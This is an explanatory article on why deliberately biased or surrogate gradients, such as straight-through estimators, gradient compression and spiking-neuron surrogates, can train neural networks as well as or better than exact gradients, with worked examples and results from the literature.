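# When following a deliberately wrong gradient trains a model better than the true one

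## What is a wrong gradient, and how can it still lower the loss?

Almost all neural network training uses gradient descent. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data with its current parameters. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The length of each step is the length of the gradient times a small number η, called the step size or learning rate.

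Many commonly used training methods deliberately replace the gradient of the loss with a different direction, and the network often turns out better as a result. A short piece of calculus explains part of this, and the rest depends on what "better" means.

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds a vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss using the chain rule. A forward pass computes the output and the loss, then a backward pass works from the loss towards the input, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn. Doing this for the whole data set at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient on a small random sample, called a minibatch. A single minibatch gradient may be far from the true gradient, but the average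 over all possible minibatches equals it. Such an estimate is called unbiased. Here we count it as exact, and call a gradient wrong only when its average differs from the true gradient.

### The loss on paper and the goal behind it

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) uses the example of a program that decides whether a document is about politics. The developer wants few mistakes on documents the program has never seen. Training cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because that number jumps as the parameters change and has zero slope between jumps. So practitioners minimise a smooth substitute such as log(1 + exp(−hy)), where h is the program's score and y is the correct label, +1 or −1.

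The stated loss is the smooth function on the training documents, while the real objective is to make few mistakes on new documents. A program can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, one that memorises its training examples makes no mistakes on them but is useless on anything else. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots the risk on a training sample beside the risk on the whole population, and the two curves have their lowest points at different parameter values. Reaching the minimum of the stated loss faster therefore does not necessarily produce a better model.

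The logarithm in this example is a surrogate loss, which is a different, easier function, and training follows its actual gradient. With a surrogate gradient, the engineer keeps the forward computation and the loss unchanged but replaces the derivative of some part in the backward pass. The literature uses both terms loosely. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, use "surrogate loss" for a function built so that its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the original one, as a way to get the exact gradient. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, use "surrogate gradient" for any direction that is biased but correlated with the true gradient.

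People make a gradient wrong in four main ways:

1. They replace a derivative. Rounding has slope zero almost everywhere, so a straight-through estimator treats it as the identity on the way back.
2. They leave out a term. Truncated backpropagation follows a long computation back for a fixed number of steps and ignores everything earlier.
3. They cut the length. Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold.
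4. They accept a biased estimate because it is cheaper or less noisy. Machines that train one network together, for instance, may send each other only the largest entries of the gradient.

### Why a wrong direction still goes downhill

Suppose the gradient of a loss f cannot change too quickly: between two points w and v it changes by at most L|w − v|, for some constant L. Such a function is L-smooth, and L is a ceiling on its curvature. Now take a step −ηg from w, where g is any vector at all. If the slope stayed what it was at w, the loss would change by −η∇f(w)·g. The slope does not stay the same, but after a distance s it has moved by at most Ls, and adding up that error over a step of length η|g| gives Lη²|g|²/2. Hence

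f(w − ηg) ≤ f(w) − η ∇f(w)·g + Lη²|g|²/2.

The product ∇f·g is positive whenever g lies less than 90 degrees from the gradient. The helpful term shrinks in proportion to η and the harmful one in proportion to η², so the helpful term outweighs the harmful one when η is small enough. Any step size below 2(∇f·g)/(L|g|²) lowers the loss, whether or not g was computed as a derivative.

If we choose the η that minimizes the right-hand side of the inequality, the loss is guaranteed to drop by at least |∇f|²cos²θ/(2L), where θ is the angle between g and the gradient. This guarantee doesn't depend on the length of g. A direction 45 degrees off keeps half of the exact gradient's guarantee and one 60 degrees off keeps a quarter, provided we tune the step size for that direction. The exact gradient still has the largest guarantee, so a wrong one can beat it only because of something this worst-case bound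 leaves out.

A function of two variables shows how a wrong gradient can still lower the loss. The function f(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²) is a long valley with steep walls in x and a nearly flat floor in y. At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 50.5 and the exact gradient is (100, 1). Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient leads to (0, 0.99) and reduces the loss to 0.49. No other step size along that line does noticeably better, and repeated steps larger than 0.02 make x oscillate with growing amplitude. With a step size of 0.01, y shrinks by one per cent each time, so the loss needs about 230 steps to fall below 0.005. Replacing the gradient with (1, 1), which points about 44 degrees away from it, reaches the minimum in a single step of size 1.

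The gradient is the steepest direction only at the starting point. There the loss falls by 100 per unit of distance along the gradient and by only 71 along (1, 1). But following the gradient leads to the foot of the wall after one unit, with the whole length of the valley still to go, while following (1, 1) leads straight to the minimum. The steepest direction also depends on the units. If x is measured on a scale ten times finer, as u = 10x, the loss becomes ½(u² + y²), a round bowl whose gradient points straight at the minimum. In the old coordinates, that direction is (1, 1).

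The wrong direction's advantage in this example depends on the starting point. From (1, −1), the same step along (1, 1) leaves a loss of 2, against 0.49 for the exact gradient, and from (−1, −1) it increases the loss. The direction worked better at (1, 1) because there it equals the gradient with each entry divided by the curvature in that entry. This is Newton's method, which uses curvature information that the gradient does not contain. Bottou and colleagues state more generally that multiplying an unbiased gradient by a positive definite matrix (one that never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more) still gives a direction of sufficient descent, provided that the matrix's stretching factors stay within fixed positive limits and its choice is unrelated to the noise.

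### Bias against variance

In real training g is random, and Bottou and colleagues prove a lemma showing that the inequality holds on average. The expected loss after the step is at most f(w) − η∇f·E[g] + Lη²E[|g|²]/2, where E is the average over the randomness. The average direction appears only in the helpful term, −η∇f·E[g]. Noise increases the harmful term, Lη²E[|g|²]/2, by increasing the average squared length of g. A biased direction can therefore do better if it is slightly less aligned with the true gradient but much less noisy.

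Gradient compression can reduce variance by accepting some bias. Suppose the gradient is again (100, 1) and a machine may transmit only one of the two entries. An unbiased scheme picks an entry at random and doubles it, sending (200, 0) or (0, 2) with equal chance, so the average is exactly (100, 1). A greedy scheme always sends the larger entry, (100, 0), so its bias has length 1. The mean squared error of any estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, which comes to 1 + 0 for the greedy scheme and 0 + 10,001 for the unbiased one. The unbiased scheme's error is as large as the squared length of the gradient. With L = 100 and the best step size for each, the guaranteed drop in expected loss is 50 for the greedy scheme and 25 for the unbiased one. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, note that the greedy rule, called Top-k, often does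 better than random selection in practice too.

Similar reasoning applies where a computation contains random choices or jumps that ordinary backpropagation cannot differentiate. Unbiased estimates exist for many such cases, but Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance of the most widely applicable one often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables. A biased estimate may then be the better choice. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) lists the conditions: the biased estimate should resemble the true gradient in direction and size, have lower variance than the unbiased estimate, and require less computation.

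A wrong gradient can be useful even if it only loosely resembles the true one. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied a search method that cannot compute the gradient and instead estimates it from pairs of loss values at randomly perturbed parameters. The method can perturb the parameters in all directions, which gives a nearly unbiased but very noisy estimate, or only along a direction thought to resemble the gradient. They derived the correlation with the true gradient above which searching only along that direction minimizes the expected squared error. For a single direction in 100 dimensions, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees. This method has a safeguard that most wrong gradients lack, because it uses the loss values to determine which way along the direction is downhill.

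### Where a biased descent stops

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, write each update direction as g = ∇f + b + n, where n is noise that averages to zero and b is the bias. They assume that |b|² is at most m|∇f|² + ζ², with m below 1. So m governs bias that shrinks along with the gradient, and ζ governs bias that remains when the gradient is gone. In its simplest form, with noise of bounded variance σ² and a small enough step size, the expected change in the loss over one step is at most

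−η(1 − m)|∇f|²/2 + ηζ²/2 + η²Lσ²/2.

If ζ is zero, SGD still reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but it needs 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many where noise dominates. Greedy compression is an example of this case. If ζ is positive, SGD is only guaranteed to bring |∇f|² down to about ζ²/(1 − m). Smaller steps remove the noise term but don't lower this floor. They also make squared bias more harmful than an equal amount of variance. The two do equal harm when ηL is near 1, which is why *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), on the training of reasoning models, can treat the smallest mean squared error as the right target there.

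In the valley, adding a constant error of length 0.5 to the exact gradient makes descent settle away from the minimum. If the error lies along y, the flat direction, descent settles at y = −0.5 with a loss of 0.125. If it lies along x, the steep direction, descent settles at x = −0.005 with a loss of 0.00125, a hundred times smaller.

These guarantees are tight in the worst case. Ajalloeian and Stich construct a biased gradient for which descent stops exactly at their bound, and Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *On the Limits of Biased Derivative Information for Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no method in a broad class can reach the neighbourhood in fewer gradient queries, up to a constant factor. But being in the neighbourhood may not mean much. One of Ajalloeian and Stich's examples is a function equal to |x| outside a rounded bottom, with 2 subtracted from its slope. To the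 right of 1, the true slope is 1 and the biased one is −1, so every step moves away from the minimum and the loss grows without bound. The theorem still holds because a slope of 1 is already inside the allowed neighbourhood.

For a given method, though, the bounds can be far too pessimistic. At the point (1, 1), the direction (1, 1) differs from the true gradient (100, 1) by 99, so m is 0.98 and the theory allows for fifty times as many steps, even though one step in this direction reaches the minimum. Demidovich and colleagues replace the limit on the size of the bias with a lower limit on the inner product of the gradient and the average update, plus an upper limit on the update's average squared length. They prove that this pair of conditions is weaker than eight earlier assumptions, so it covers more methods. It is also closer to what the descent inequality requires.

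Experiments with a known bias show the same pattern. Maheswaranathan and colleagues added a random bias to the gradients of random quadratic losses. The loss fell quickly at first, while the biased gradient still agreed with the true one. Progress then slowed to the pace of random search as the true gradient shrank and the bias dominated. A wrong gradient may work very well early in training and be useless by the end, so it is hard to say simply that it "beats" the exact one.

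### What counts as beating the exact gradient

To show that a wrong gradient trains a model better than the true one, an experiment must give both methods equal compute, tune the step size separately for each, use several random seeds, and measure performance on the real objective. Where the exact gradient is zero or infeasible to compute, the wrong gradient should be compared with the best unbiased estimate that uses the same compute.

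In the valley, which direction lowers the loss more depends on the step size they share, which is why step size comes up first in practice. With a step of 0.01, the exact gradient reduces the loss to 0.49, while (1, 1) reduces it only to 49.5. With a step of 1, (1, 1) reduces the loss to zero, while the exact gradient moves x to −99 and raises the loss to about 490,000.

This happens in published work, and most of the careful evidence concerns optimisers for language models, the rules that turn a gradient into an update. The standard one, AdamW, rescales each entry of a running average of gradients, and newer ones such as Muon transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once, so none of them steps along the gradient itself. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW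 recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Earlier papers had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for many rival optimisers over baselines of that kind. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no speedup exceeded 1.4 times, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1 times. Rankings also changed late in training as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimisers halfway through could give the wrong winner.

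An advantage sometimes survives a fair test. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a reported improvement to Muon's weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The share of the gain that survived equal tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as model size increased eightfold. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a newer variant of Muon kept a 20 to 30% speedup at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with the length of training.

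Equal compute can be defined in several ways, and the choice can change which method wins. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which used small models and five seeds, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons at equal data. At equal training time, Muon led on images but AdamW led on language, because the reference version of Muon spent more than half of the training time computing its update. The choice of unit matters even more for methods that search without gradients. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports rankings that depend on whether the budget is measured in updates, loss evaluations or elapsed time. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) sensibly recommends checking, for every speedup, which resource was measured, what target the runs had to reach, and who tuned the baseline.

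Seeds matter because the starting point can decide the result, as it did between (1, 1) and (1, −1). *Insights on Muon from Simple Quadratics* (2026) compares methods from 100 random starting points for each function and counts wins. That would take too much compute for a large network. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a feasible alternative. It gives every optimiser the same number of tuning trials on runs a fifth of the full length, then trains each winner at full length with three seeds and reports only the final score. This took about 1,400 GPU-hours in total.

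The score should be accuracy on new data, return in the environment, or the model's performance in the form people will use. Even then, the explanation for a win can be wrong. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, using a very noisy estimate of the gradient of expected reward from sampled behaviour. Subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the reward from the current situation, removes some of the noise without adding bias. Several groups made the baseline depend on the action as well, added a correction term meant to keep the estimate unbiased, and reported faster learning. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the variance into its sources and found that on common benchmarks the learned action-dependent baseline removed hardly any more noise than an ordinary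 one. They then read the released code for three of these methods and found that each departed from the unbiased formula in ways that reduced variance by adding bias. The reported gains depended on these departures, so methods described as unbiased had done better by using a biased gradient. When Tucker and colleagues made the ordinary baseline account for the time remaining in the task, which most implementations ignored, it outperformed the action-dependent version without adding bias.

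## What do you follow when the true gradient is zero?

The reinforcement-learning methods that Tucker and colleagues examined had a usable unbiased gradient available, but backpropagation through a network that rounds its numbers does not. Rounding sends every number between 0.5 and 1.5 to 1, so a small change in the input leaves the output unchanged, and the derivative is zero. At 0.5 and 1.5, the output jumps and has no derivative. The same problem occurs with a threshold, which outputs 1 above some value and 0 below it, and with a spiking neuron, a model of a brain cell that adds up its input and fires a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Wherever such a step lies between a parameter and the loss, the chain rule multiplies by zero and the parameter never changes.

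Engineers accept this because rounded networks take fewer resources to run. Storing a weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) in 2 bits rather than 16 cuts its memory eightfold. Rounding a finished network, known as post-training quantisation, takes little computation, but accuracy can collapse when each weight can take only a few values. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) rounds during training as well, so that the weights can adapt to one another's rounding errors. This requires a substitute for the zero gradient, usually the straight-through estimator (STE).

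### The straight-through estimator step by step

For every weight, the training program stores a continuous number w, often called the latent or shadow weight, which it throws away at the end. One training step goes as follows:

1. Round w to the nearest allowed level, Q(w), and compute the loss with Q(w).
2. Run backpropagation as usual, down to the derivative of the loss with respect to Q(w).
3. At the rounding step, multiply by 1 where the chain rule asks for the true derivative, 0.
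4. Subtract η times the result from the stored w, and leave Q(w) to follow when w crosses a boundary.

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s, which trained a single threshold unit as if the threshold were the identity function.

Suppose a model has one weight w, with Q(w) = round(w) and the loss (Q(w) − t)². The exact gradient is 2(Q(w) − t) times zero, while the STE gives 2(Q(w) − t). With t = 2, a starting weight of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, Q is 0 at first and the STE gives −4, so w rises to 0.6. Q is now 1 and the STE gives −2, so w rises by 0.2 per step until it reaches 1.6. Q is then 2, the loss is zero, and w stops changing. The exact gradient would have left w at 0.2. The stored weight ends at 1.6 rather than 2, but this does no harm because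 the finished model uses only Q(w).

If the target lies between two levels, w never settles. Suppose t = 1.3. The rounded weight's lowest possible loss is 0.09, at Q = 1. But the estimator there is −0.6, so w keeps rising until it passes 1.5. Then Q becomes 2, the estimator becomes +1.4, and w falls back. With a small step size, w stays close to 1.5, rising at speed 0.6 and falling at speed 1.4. For the rises and falls to balance, w must spend 70% of its time below 1.5 and 30% above it. The average of Q is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, which is the target, although no single value of Q equals it.

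However, a developer deploys the weight's value at one moment, not its average. Stopping at a random moment gives Q = 2 with a probability of 30%, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, more than twice the best possible. A smaller step size slows the climb and the fall equally, so the proportions stay the same. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this balance for any two neighbouring levels on either side of a minimum, showing that the weight stays longer at the level with the weaker gradient. That is usually the better level, but the weight doesn't settle there.

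### What the stored weight is for

Keeping the unrounded weight lets small updates add up until they change the rounded value. Suppose the program in the example instead rounded w after every step and threw the remainder away. With a step size of 0.01, an update from 1 would reach 1.006 and round back to 1, whatever the target. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) point out in *Beyond Discreteness* that when steps are small, such a method gets stuck at any setting of the weights.

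On this view, the stored weights need not make a good network themselves. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, at three levels per weight, and measured the loss with both the rounded weights and the stored ones. The loss of the stored weights rose substantially during training, while that of the rounded weights stayed much lower. This counts against explanations in which QAT works by finding a good continuous network that survives rounding.

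The same paper shows why a small enough step no longer guarantees a lower loss. A rounded weight jumps by a whole level s or not at all. Making η smaller makes jumps rarer without making them smaller, so the harmful curvature term now shrinks only in proportion to η, just as the helpful term does. If the stored weight is equally likely to be anywhere between its two boundaries, Xu and colleagues' bound on the expected change, for a single weight that follows its own gradient g, is

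−ηg² + ηLs|g|/2.

This is negative only when |g| exceeds Ls/2. In the rounding example, L is 2 and s is 1, so |g| must exceed 1. At Q = 2, |g| is 1.4 and the jump down to 1 lowers the loss, but at Q = 1, |g| is 0.6 and the jump up to 2 raises it. The estimator makes both jumps, so a network on a coarse grid can stop improving at a loss that no step size can reduce further.

*Beyond Shadow Weights* models the crossings as random, but real crossings depend on each weight's past values. A close relative of the STE also never converges in some simple cases. In *ProxQuant*, Bai, Wang and Liberty (2019) proposed an alternative that pulls the continuous weights gently towards the allowed levels between gradient steps. They proved that it reaches a stationary point under mild smoothness assumptions, and that a "lazy" variant can fail to do so in the same setting. ProxQuant beat the best earlier results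 for image and sequence networks with binary weights, and matched them when the weights had more levels.

### Which substitute derivative works

The 1 in step 3 is one possible choice, and for activations (the outputs of neurons, as opposed to weights) the choice can determine whether training works. Judging a substitute requires a true gradient to compare it with, and Yin and colleagues found one by averaging over data. Consider a neuron that outputs 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. In a small data set, turning w slightly usually doesn't change the output for any example. In an infinite population of inputs, it always changes the output for a thin wedge of them, so the average loss changes smoothly as w turns. Backpropagation doesn't detect this slope because it averages the gradients of single examples, which are all zero.

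Their theorem concerns a network with two trainable layers, a binary activation between them, normally distributed inputs, infinitely many training examples, and labels produced by a network of the same shape. They compared replacing the activation's derivative with the slope of three functions: the identity, whose slope is 1 everywhere; the ReLU, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones; and the clipped ReLU, whose slope is 1 only between 0 and 1. With a small enough step size, training with the ReLU or clipped ReLU slope lowers the population loss at every step and converges to a stationary point or a minimum.

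The identity update fails even though it never points uphill and its inner product with the true gradient is twice that of the ReLU update. The problem is its length near the network's spurious minimum, where w points exactly opposite to the correct direction. As w approaches that point, the ReLU update shrinks to zero, but the identity update generally keeps its length and becomes perpendicular to the true gradient. The helpful term in the descent inequality then vanishes while the harmful one remains, and the loss begins to rise.

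Leaving a bad minimum does little harm, and in this small network the identity's average update does vanish at the correct solution, so the theorem is less worrying than the experiments. On the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network with 4-bit activations reached 91.2% accuracy on held-out images with the clipped ReLU, 86.6% with the ReLU and 54.2% with the identity. Yin and colleagues then continued training the clipped-ReLU and ReLU networks with the identity, at a tiny step size of 0.00001. The training loss rose within 20 epochs (passes through the data), and 200 more epochs at the normal step size ended in a much worse minimum. At 2 bits the ReLU also failed, reaching 48.1% against 88.4% for the clipped version. On a shallow network for handwritten digits, all three scored between 98.4% and 99.4%. A slightly wrong derivative in one layer does little damage, but a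 deep network multiplies many of them together.

The identity is an excellent choice under other assumptions. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) fixes the output layer, starts the first layer at zero and uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a set margin. If the network is wide enough, all its neurons then move along a single line and can be described by one vector u. Each update of u is exactly a subgradient step (the counterpart of a gradient step for functions with corners) on the convex loss max(0, −y u·x), where x is the input and y is its label, +1 or −1. Along this path, the surrogate gradient for the original loss is therefore a true descent direction for this convex loss.

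Because the loss is convex, Ying could analyse how well the trained network does on new examples, a question that doesn't arise in the theory of infinite data. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained weights, the network can't have memorised much. Ying bounded that change and showed that with n examples and n² steps, the surrogate loss on new data exceeds its best possible value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a gap of width γ separates the two classes and no input is longer than R, a single pass gives an expected excess error of at most R²/(γ²n), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The inputs need not follow a normal distribution. However, the trained network computes only a linear classifier, so we can learn little from the result about networks that need their hidden layer.

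Jeong and colleagues studied a harder case, in which both weights and activations are binary and the data are finite. They used the identity for the weights and the ReLU for the activations, with normally distributed inputs and a fixed, known second layer. With n weights and N examples, the combined estimate is close to a constant times w − w*, where w* is the correct binary vector, with an error of order √(n/N). The estimate is therefore nearly the true gradient of a smooth bowl centred on w*, even though the function being trained is jagged. When N is large enough, a stored weight with the wrong sign returns to the correct sign after one step and keeps it for many steps. Averaging the rounded weights over time and rounding the result recovers w* once N is of order n². The same method works in the rounding example, where the average of Q is 1.3 and rounds to 1.

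The proof requires on the order of n⁴ examples for all the weights to be right at once, though about n² seemed to be enough in simulations. With noisy labels, the weights repeatedly reach w* exactly and then leave it. Jeong and colleagues consider this movement useful because it keeps the method from getting stuck.

In their experiments, the method's success also depended on how the inputs were distributed. It mostly failed when they drew the inputs from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, or as random zeros and ones, and more data did not help. Normalising the inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation largely fixed the problem. A small binary network for handwritten digits reached about 96% training accuracy with normalisation, but stuck at about 30% without it.

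The spacing and range of the levels matter as well as the derivative. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) derives how training proceeds for linear regression with rounded weights and inputs, in the limit of very many dimensions and with each example used once. The error on new data stays on a plateau for a long time, then drops sharply and levels off. The length of the plateau depends on the range of the levels, so someone who picked a poor range might stop before the drop and conclude that the method does not work. With very few bits, the error can also go up and down during training.

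### Do refined estimators improve on the simple one?

A straight line approximates a staircase poorly, so many researchers have proposed replacing the staircase with smoother functions whose slope varies within each step. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, list 15 of these functions and argue that, for weights, using them instead of a straight line makes almost no difference.

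The loss depends only on the rounded weights, so a custom estimator can only change how fast a weight moves between two rounding boundaries. Suppose the estimator's slope is 1 in the left half of a cell of width 1 and ½ in the right half. Under a constant gradient, a weight crosses the left half in half a unit of time and the right half in one unit, for a total of 1.5. A plain STE with two-thirds of the step size also takes 1.5 units to cross the cell. A weight that starts in the middle under the custom estimator is half a unit of time from the left boundary and one unit from the right. Under the plain STE, a weight has those same travel times if it starts a third of the way across. The two weights then reach either boundary at the same time, so the two networks have the same rounded weights and receive the same gradients. Schoenbauer and colleagues prove that with plain SGD this correspondence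 holds up to an error of order η² per step, plus any small disagreements that have already built up. The Adam optimiser divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels the slope, so with Adam the plain STE needs no adjustment.

In a small digit-recognition network with 2-bit weights, 98.3% of the rounded weights agreed between the plain STE and the custom version at the end of training, compared with 98.7% when the only change was a 1% larger step size for the custom version. For the 50-layer network ResNet50 on the ImageNet photo collection, agreement was 68.9%, compared with 75.6% for the 1% change. The custom version did not improve validation accuracy on ImageNet, which was 69.8% for the plain STE and 68.8% for the custom one with SGD, and 70.0% and 69.4% with Adam. The ImageNet results support the practical advice better than they support the theory. Leaving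 out the adjustment lowered agreement only to 67.5%, so small differences accumulate in a network of that size whatever their cause.

This is consistent with the large differences that Yin and colleagues found, because their substitutes were for activations. A stored weight keeps its value from one step to the next, so adjusting its starting value can compensate for a change in how fast it moves. An activation is recomputed for each input, so it has no starting value to adjust, and a wrong slope there changes how the gradient splits among all the earlier layers. The equivalence also requires small steps and a slope that stays above zero. A developer who wants better low-bit weights would do well to tune the step size and starting weights before trying a new estimator.

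### Low-bit language models

Language models account for most of the memory use, and there are two ways to get one whose weights take very few values. BitNet and its successor BitNet b1.58, which allows each weight only the values −1, 0 and +1, train with low-bit weights from the start. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) contrasts these with conversions of a finished model. Xu and colleagues tested an intermediate approach, which repairs a converted model by training it further.

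They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on web text. With the STE, perplexity was 11.1 at 8 bits, 14.2 at 4 bits and 359 at what they call 2 bits, which is three levels per weight. The three-level model got nothing right on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. At least for this model and length of training, the STE recovers most of the performance lost to quantization at 4 bits but very little at three levels.

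Xu and colleagues also tried a method that keeps no precise copy of each weight. It moves each rounded weight up or down one level at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its gradient, so that on average it imitates the crossings that the STE produces. An optional setting favours weights with large gradients over the rest. At 4 and 8 bits the method reached perplexities of 14.4 and 11.1, about the same as the STE. At three levels it cut perplexity from 359 to 202, a large improvement, but the model remained close to useless, and its average score on the downstream tests rose only from 30.5 to 31.8. The saving in memory may matter more. Without the precise copies, peak use during training fell by 26% at three levels.

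So both the precise copy and the usual form of the estimator can be replaced. Both methods still use the gradient of the loss at the rounded weights to guide which jumps they make. That gradient is the correct derivative of the network as a smooth function. It is wrong only as a prediction of what a jump of a full level will do, and the prediction gets worse as the levels get further apart.

### Spiking neurons and random firing

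Researchers who train spiking networks usually replace the derivative of the threshold with a surrogate, a bump that is large when the neuron's input is near the threshold and small far from it. Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, show that for a single noisy neuron, the surrogate is the exact derivative of the expected output if the bump used in the backward pass matches the noise in the forward pass. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 with probability p = σ(β(u − θ)) and 0 otherwise, where u is its accumulated input, θ is the threshold, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets its steepness. The expected output is then p, and its derivative with respect to u is βp(1 − p), a bump centered on the threshold.

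With more layers this stops being exact. A neuron in the second layer receives actual spikes rather than their expected values, and the average of a product of dependent quantities is not the product of their averages. Gygax and Zenke connect the surrogate to stochastic automatic differentiation, a way to differentiate programs that make random choices. Raising p by a tiny amount dp turns a 0 into a 1 with probability dp/(1 − p). Computing an unbiased derivative requires running the rest of the program with that alternative outcome and comparing the results. Backpropagation can pass back only one number, so a smoothed version averages the effect of the flip in advance, which is correct only if everything downstream is linear. For a random bit, this average can be set to 1, which gives the straight-through estimator again. A surrogate gradient in a deep noisy network therefore has a principled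 derivation, but as a biased estimate with low variance.

Most spiking networks in use have no noise, and the justification is even weaker for them. A deterministic neuron is the limit as β grows without bound. In that limit, a matching bump would be infinitely tall and narrow. People use a much wider bump because it works, whereas training becomes unstable as the bump approaches the limit.

A wide bump can reverse the sign of a derivative, as Gygax and Zenke show with an example using smooth neurons, where the true gradient exists. One neuron feeds two others through weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and the output is the first of these two minus the second. With the true steepness of 100, the neuron behind the weight of 0.1 is nearly saturated, so its output barely responds to its input and the positive path dominates. A backward pass with a steepness of 25 treats that neuron as responsive. The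 negative path then dominates because its weight is larger, and the derivative changes sign. Gygax and Zenke also added up the surrogate gradient around a closed loop in parameter space. The total must be zero for the gradient of any function, but here it was not, so in general there is no hidden loss that surrogate gradients descend, unlike in Ying's special case.

### Choosing at random

Some models make random choices by design, for example which of several components should handle an input. The parameters then set the probabilities of these choices, and the expected loss has an ordinary, non-zero gradient, but estimating it from samples is difficult.

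Suppose a bit b is 1 with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is now the trainable parameter, and the loss is (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when b is 1 and 0.2025 when b is 0, so p should go to zero. The exact gradient of the expected loss with respect to θ is 0.1 × p(1 − p), where 0.1 is the difference between the two losses. At p = ½, the gradient is 0.025.

The REINFORCE estimator multiplies the observed loss by the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled outcome, which here is b − p. At p = ½ it gives 0.151 after a 1 and −0.101 after a 0, and the average is exactly 0.025. It never differentiates the loss, so it works for any loss. But if the model has 1,000 such bits and their losses are added together, the total is about 252, and the estimate for each bit swings between about +126 and −126 around an average of 0.025. Subtracting the average loss as a baseline removes most of this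 noise. Random variation in the other 999 bits still contributes a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is about 30 times the average.

The straight-through estimator treats the sampled bit b as if it were p, and multiplies the slope of the loss, 2(b − 0.45), by p(1 − p). At p = ½, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25 however many other bits there are, because each bit's slope depends only on its own part of the loss. The estimate's average is p(1 − p) × 2(p − 0.45). For p between 0 and 1, this equals the exact gradient only at p = ½, and it reaches zero at p = 0.45. Training stops there with an expected loss of 0.2475, although 0.2025 is achievable. As with the rounded weight, the estimator brings the average outcome to the target even though no single outcome can equal it.

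The error comes from using the slope at one end instead of the difference in loss between the two ends. ReinMax, a method from 2023, averages the slopes at both ends, which is the trapezium rule from numerical integration. In the example, the slopes are 1.1 and −0.9, and their average is 0.1, exactly the true difference. One sample is enough, because ReinMax can weight each slope to make up for how often its outcome occurs. For a single bit, it multiplies the slope by (1 − p)/2 after a 1 and by p/2 after a 0. The rule is exact for any quadratic loss, but not for a loss such as b⁴, where the true difference is 1 and the average slope is 2.

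Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in 2017, replaces a discrete choice with a blend of the options. It adds random noise to each option's score, divides by a number called the temperature, and turns the results into proportions that sum to one. The blend's loss is a surrogate loss with a true gradient. At a high temperature, the blends differ greatly from the choices the finished model will make. Lowering the temperature brings them closer, but it also makes the derivative almost zero for most samples and very large for a few, which increases the variance. A straight-through variant makes a definite choice in the forward pass and uses the blend's derivative in the backward pass.

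All these biased estimators need the slope of the loss with respect to the choice. That slope is available when a network routes its own signals, but not when the loss comes from a game score or a human judge's verdict. In those cases, people usually estimate the gradient with REINFORCE or methods derived from it, although these estimates are noisy.

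## Why does the exact gradient fail in long or unstable computations?

Engineers have built differentiable simulators for robots, fluids and molecules, which let backpropagation compute gradients without noisy estimates such as REINFORCE. The derivatives are correct and mostly non-zero, but training on them often fails. Methods that ignore the derivatives, or take them from a different system, often do better.

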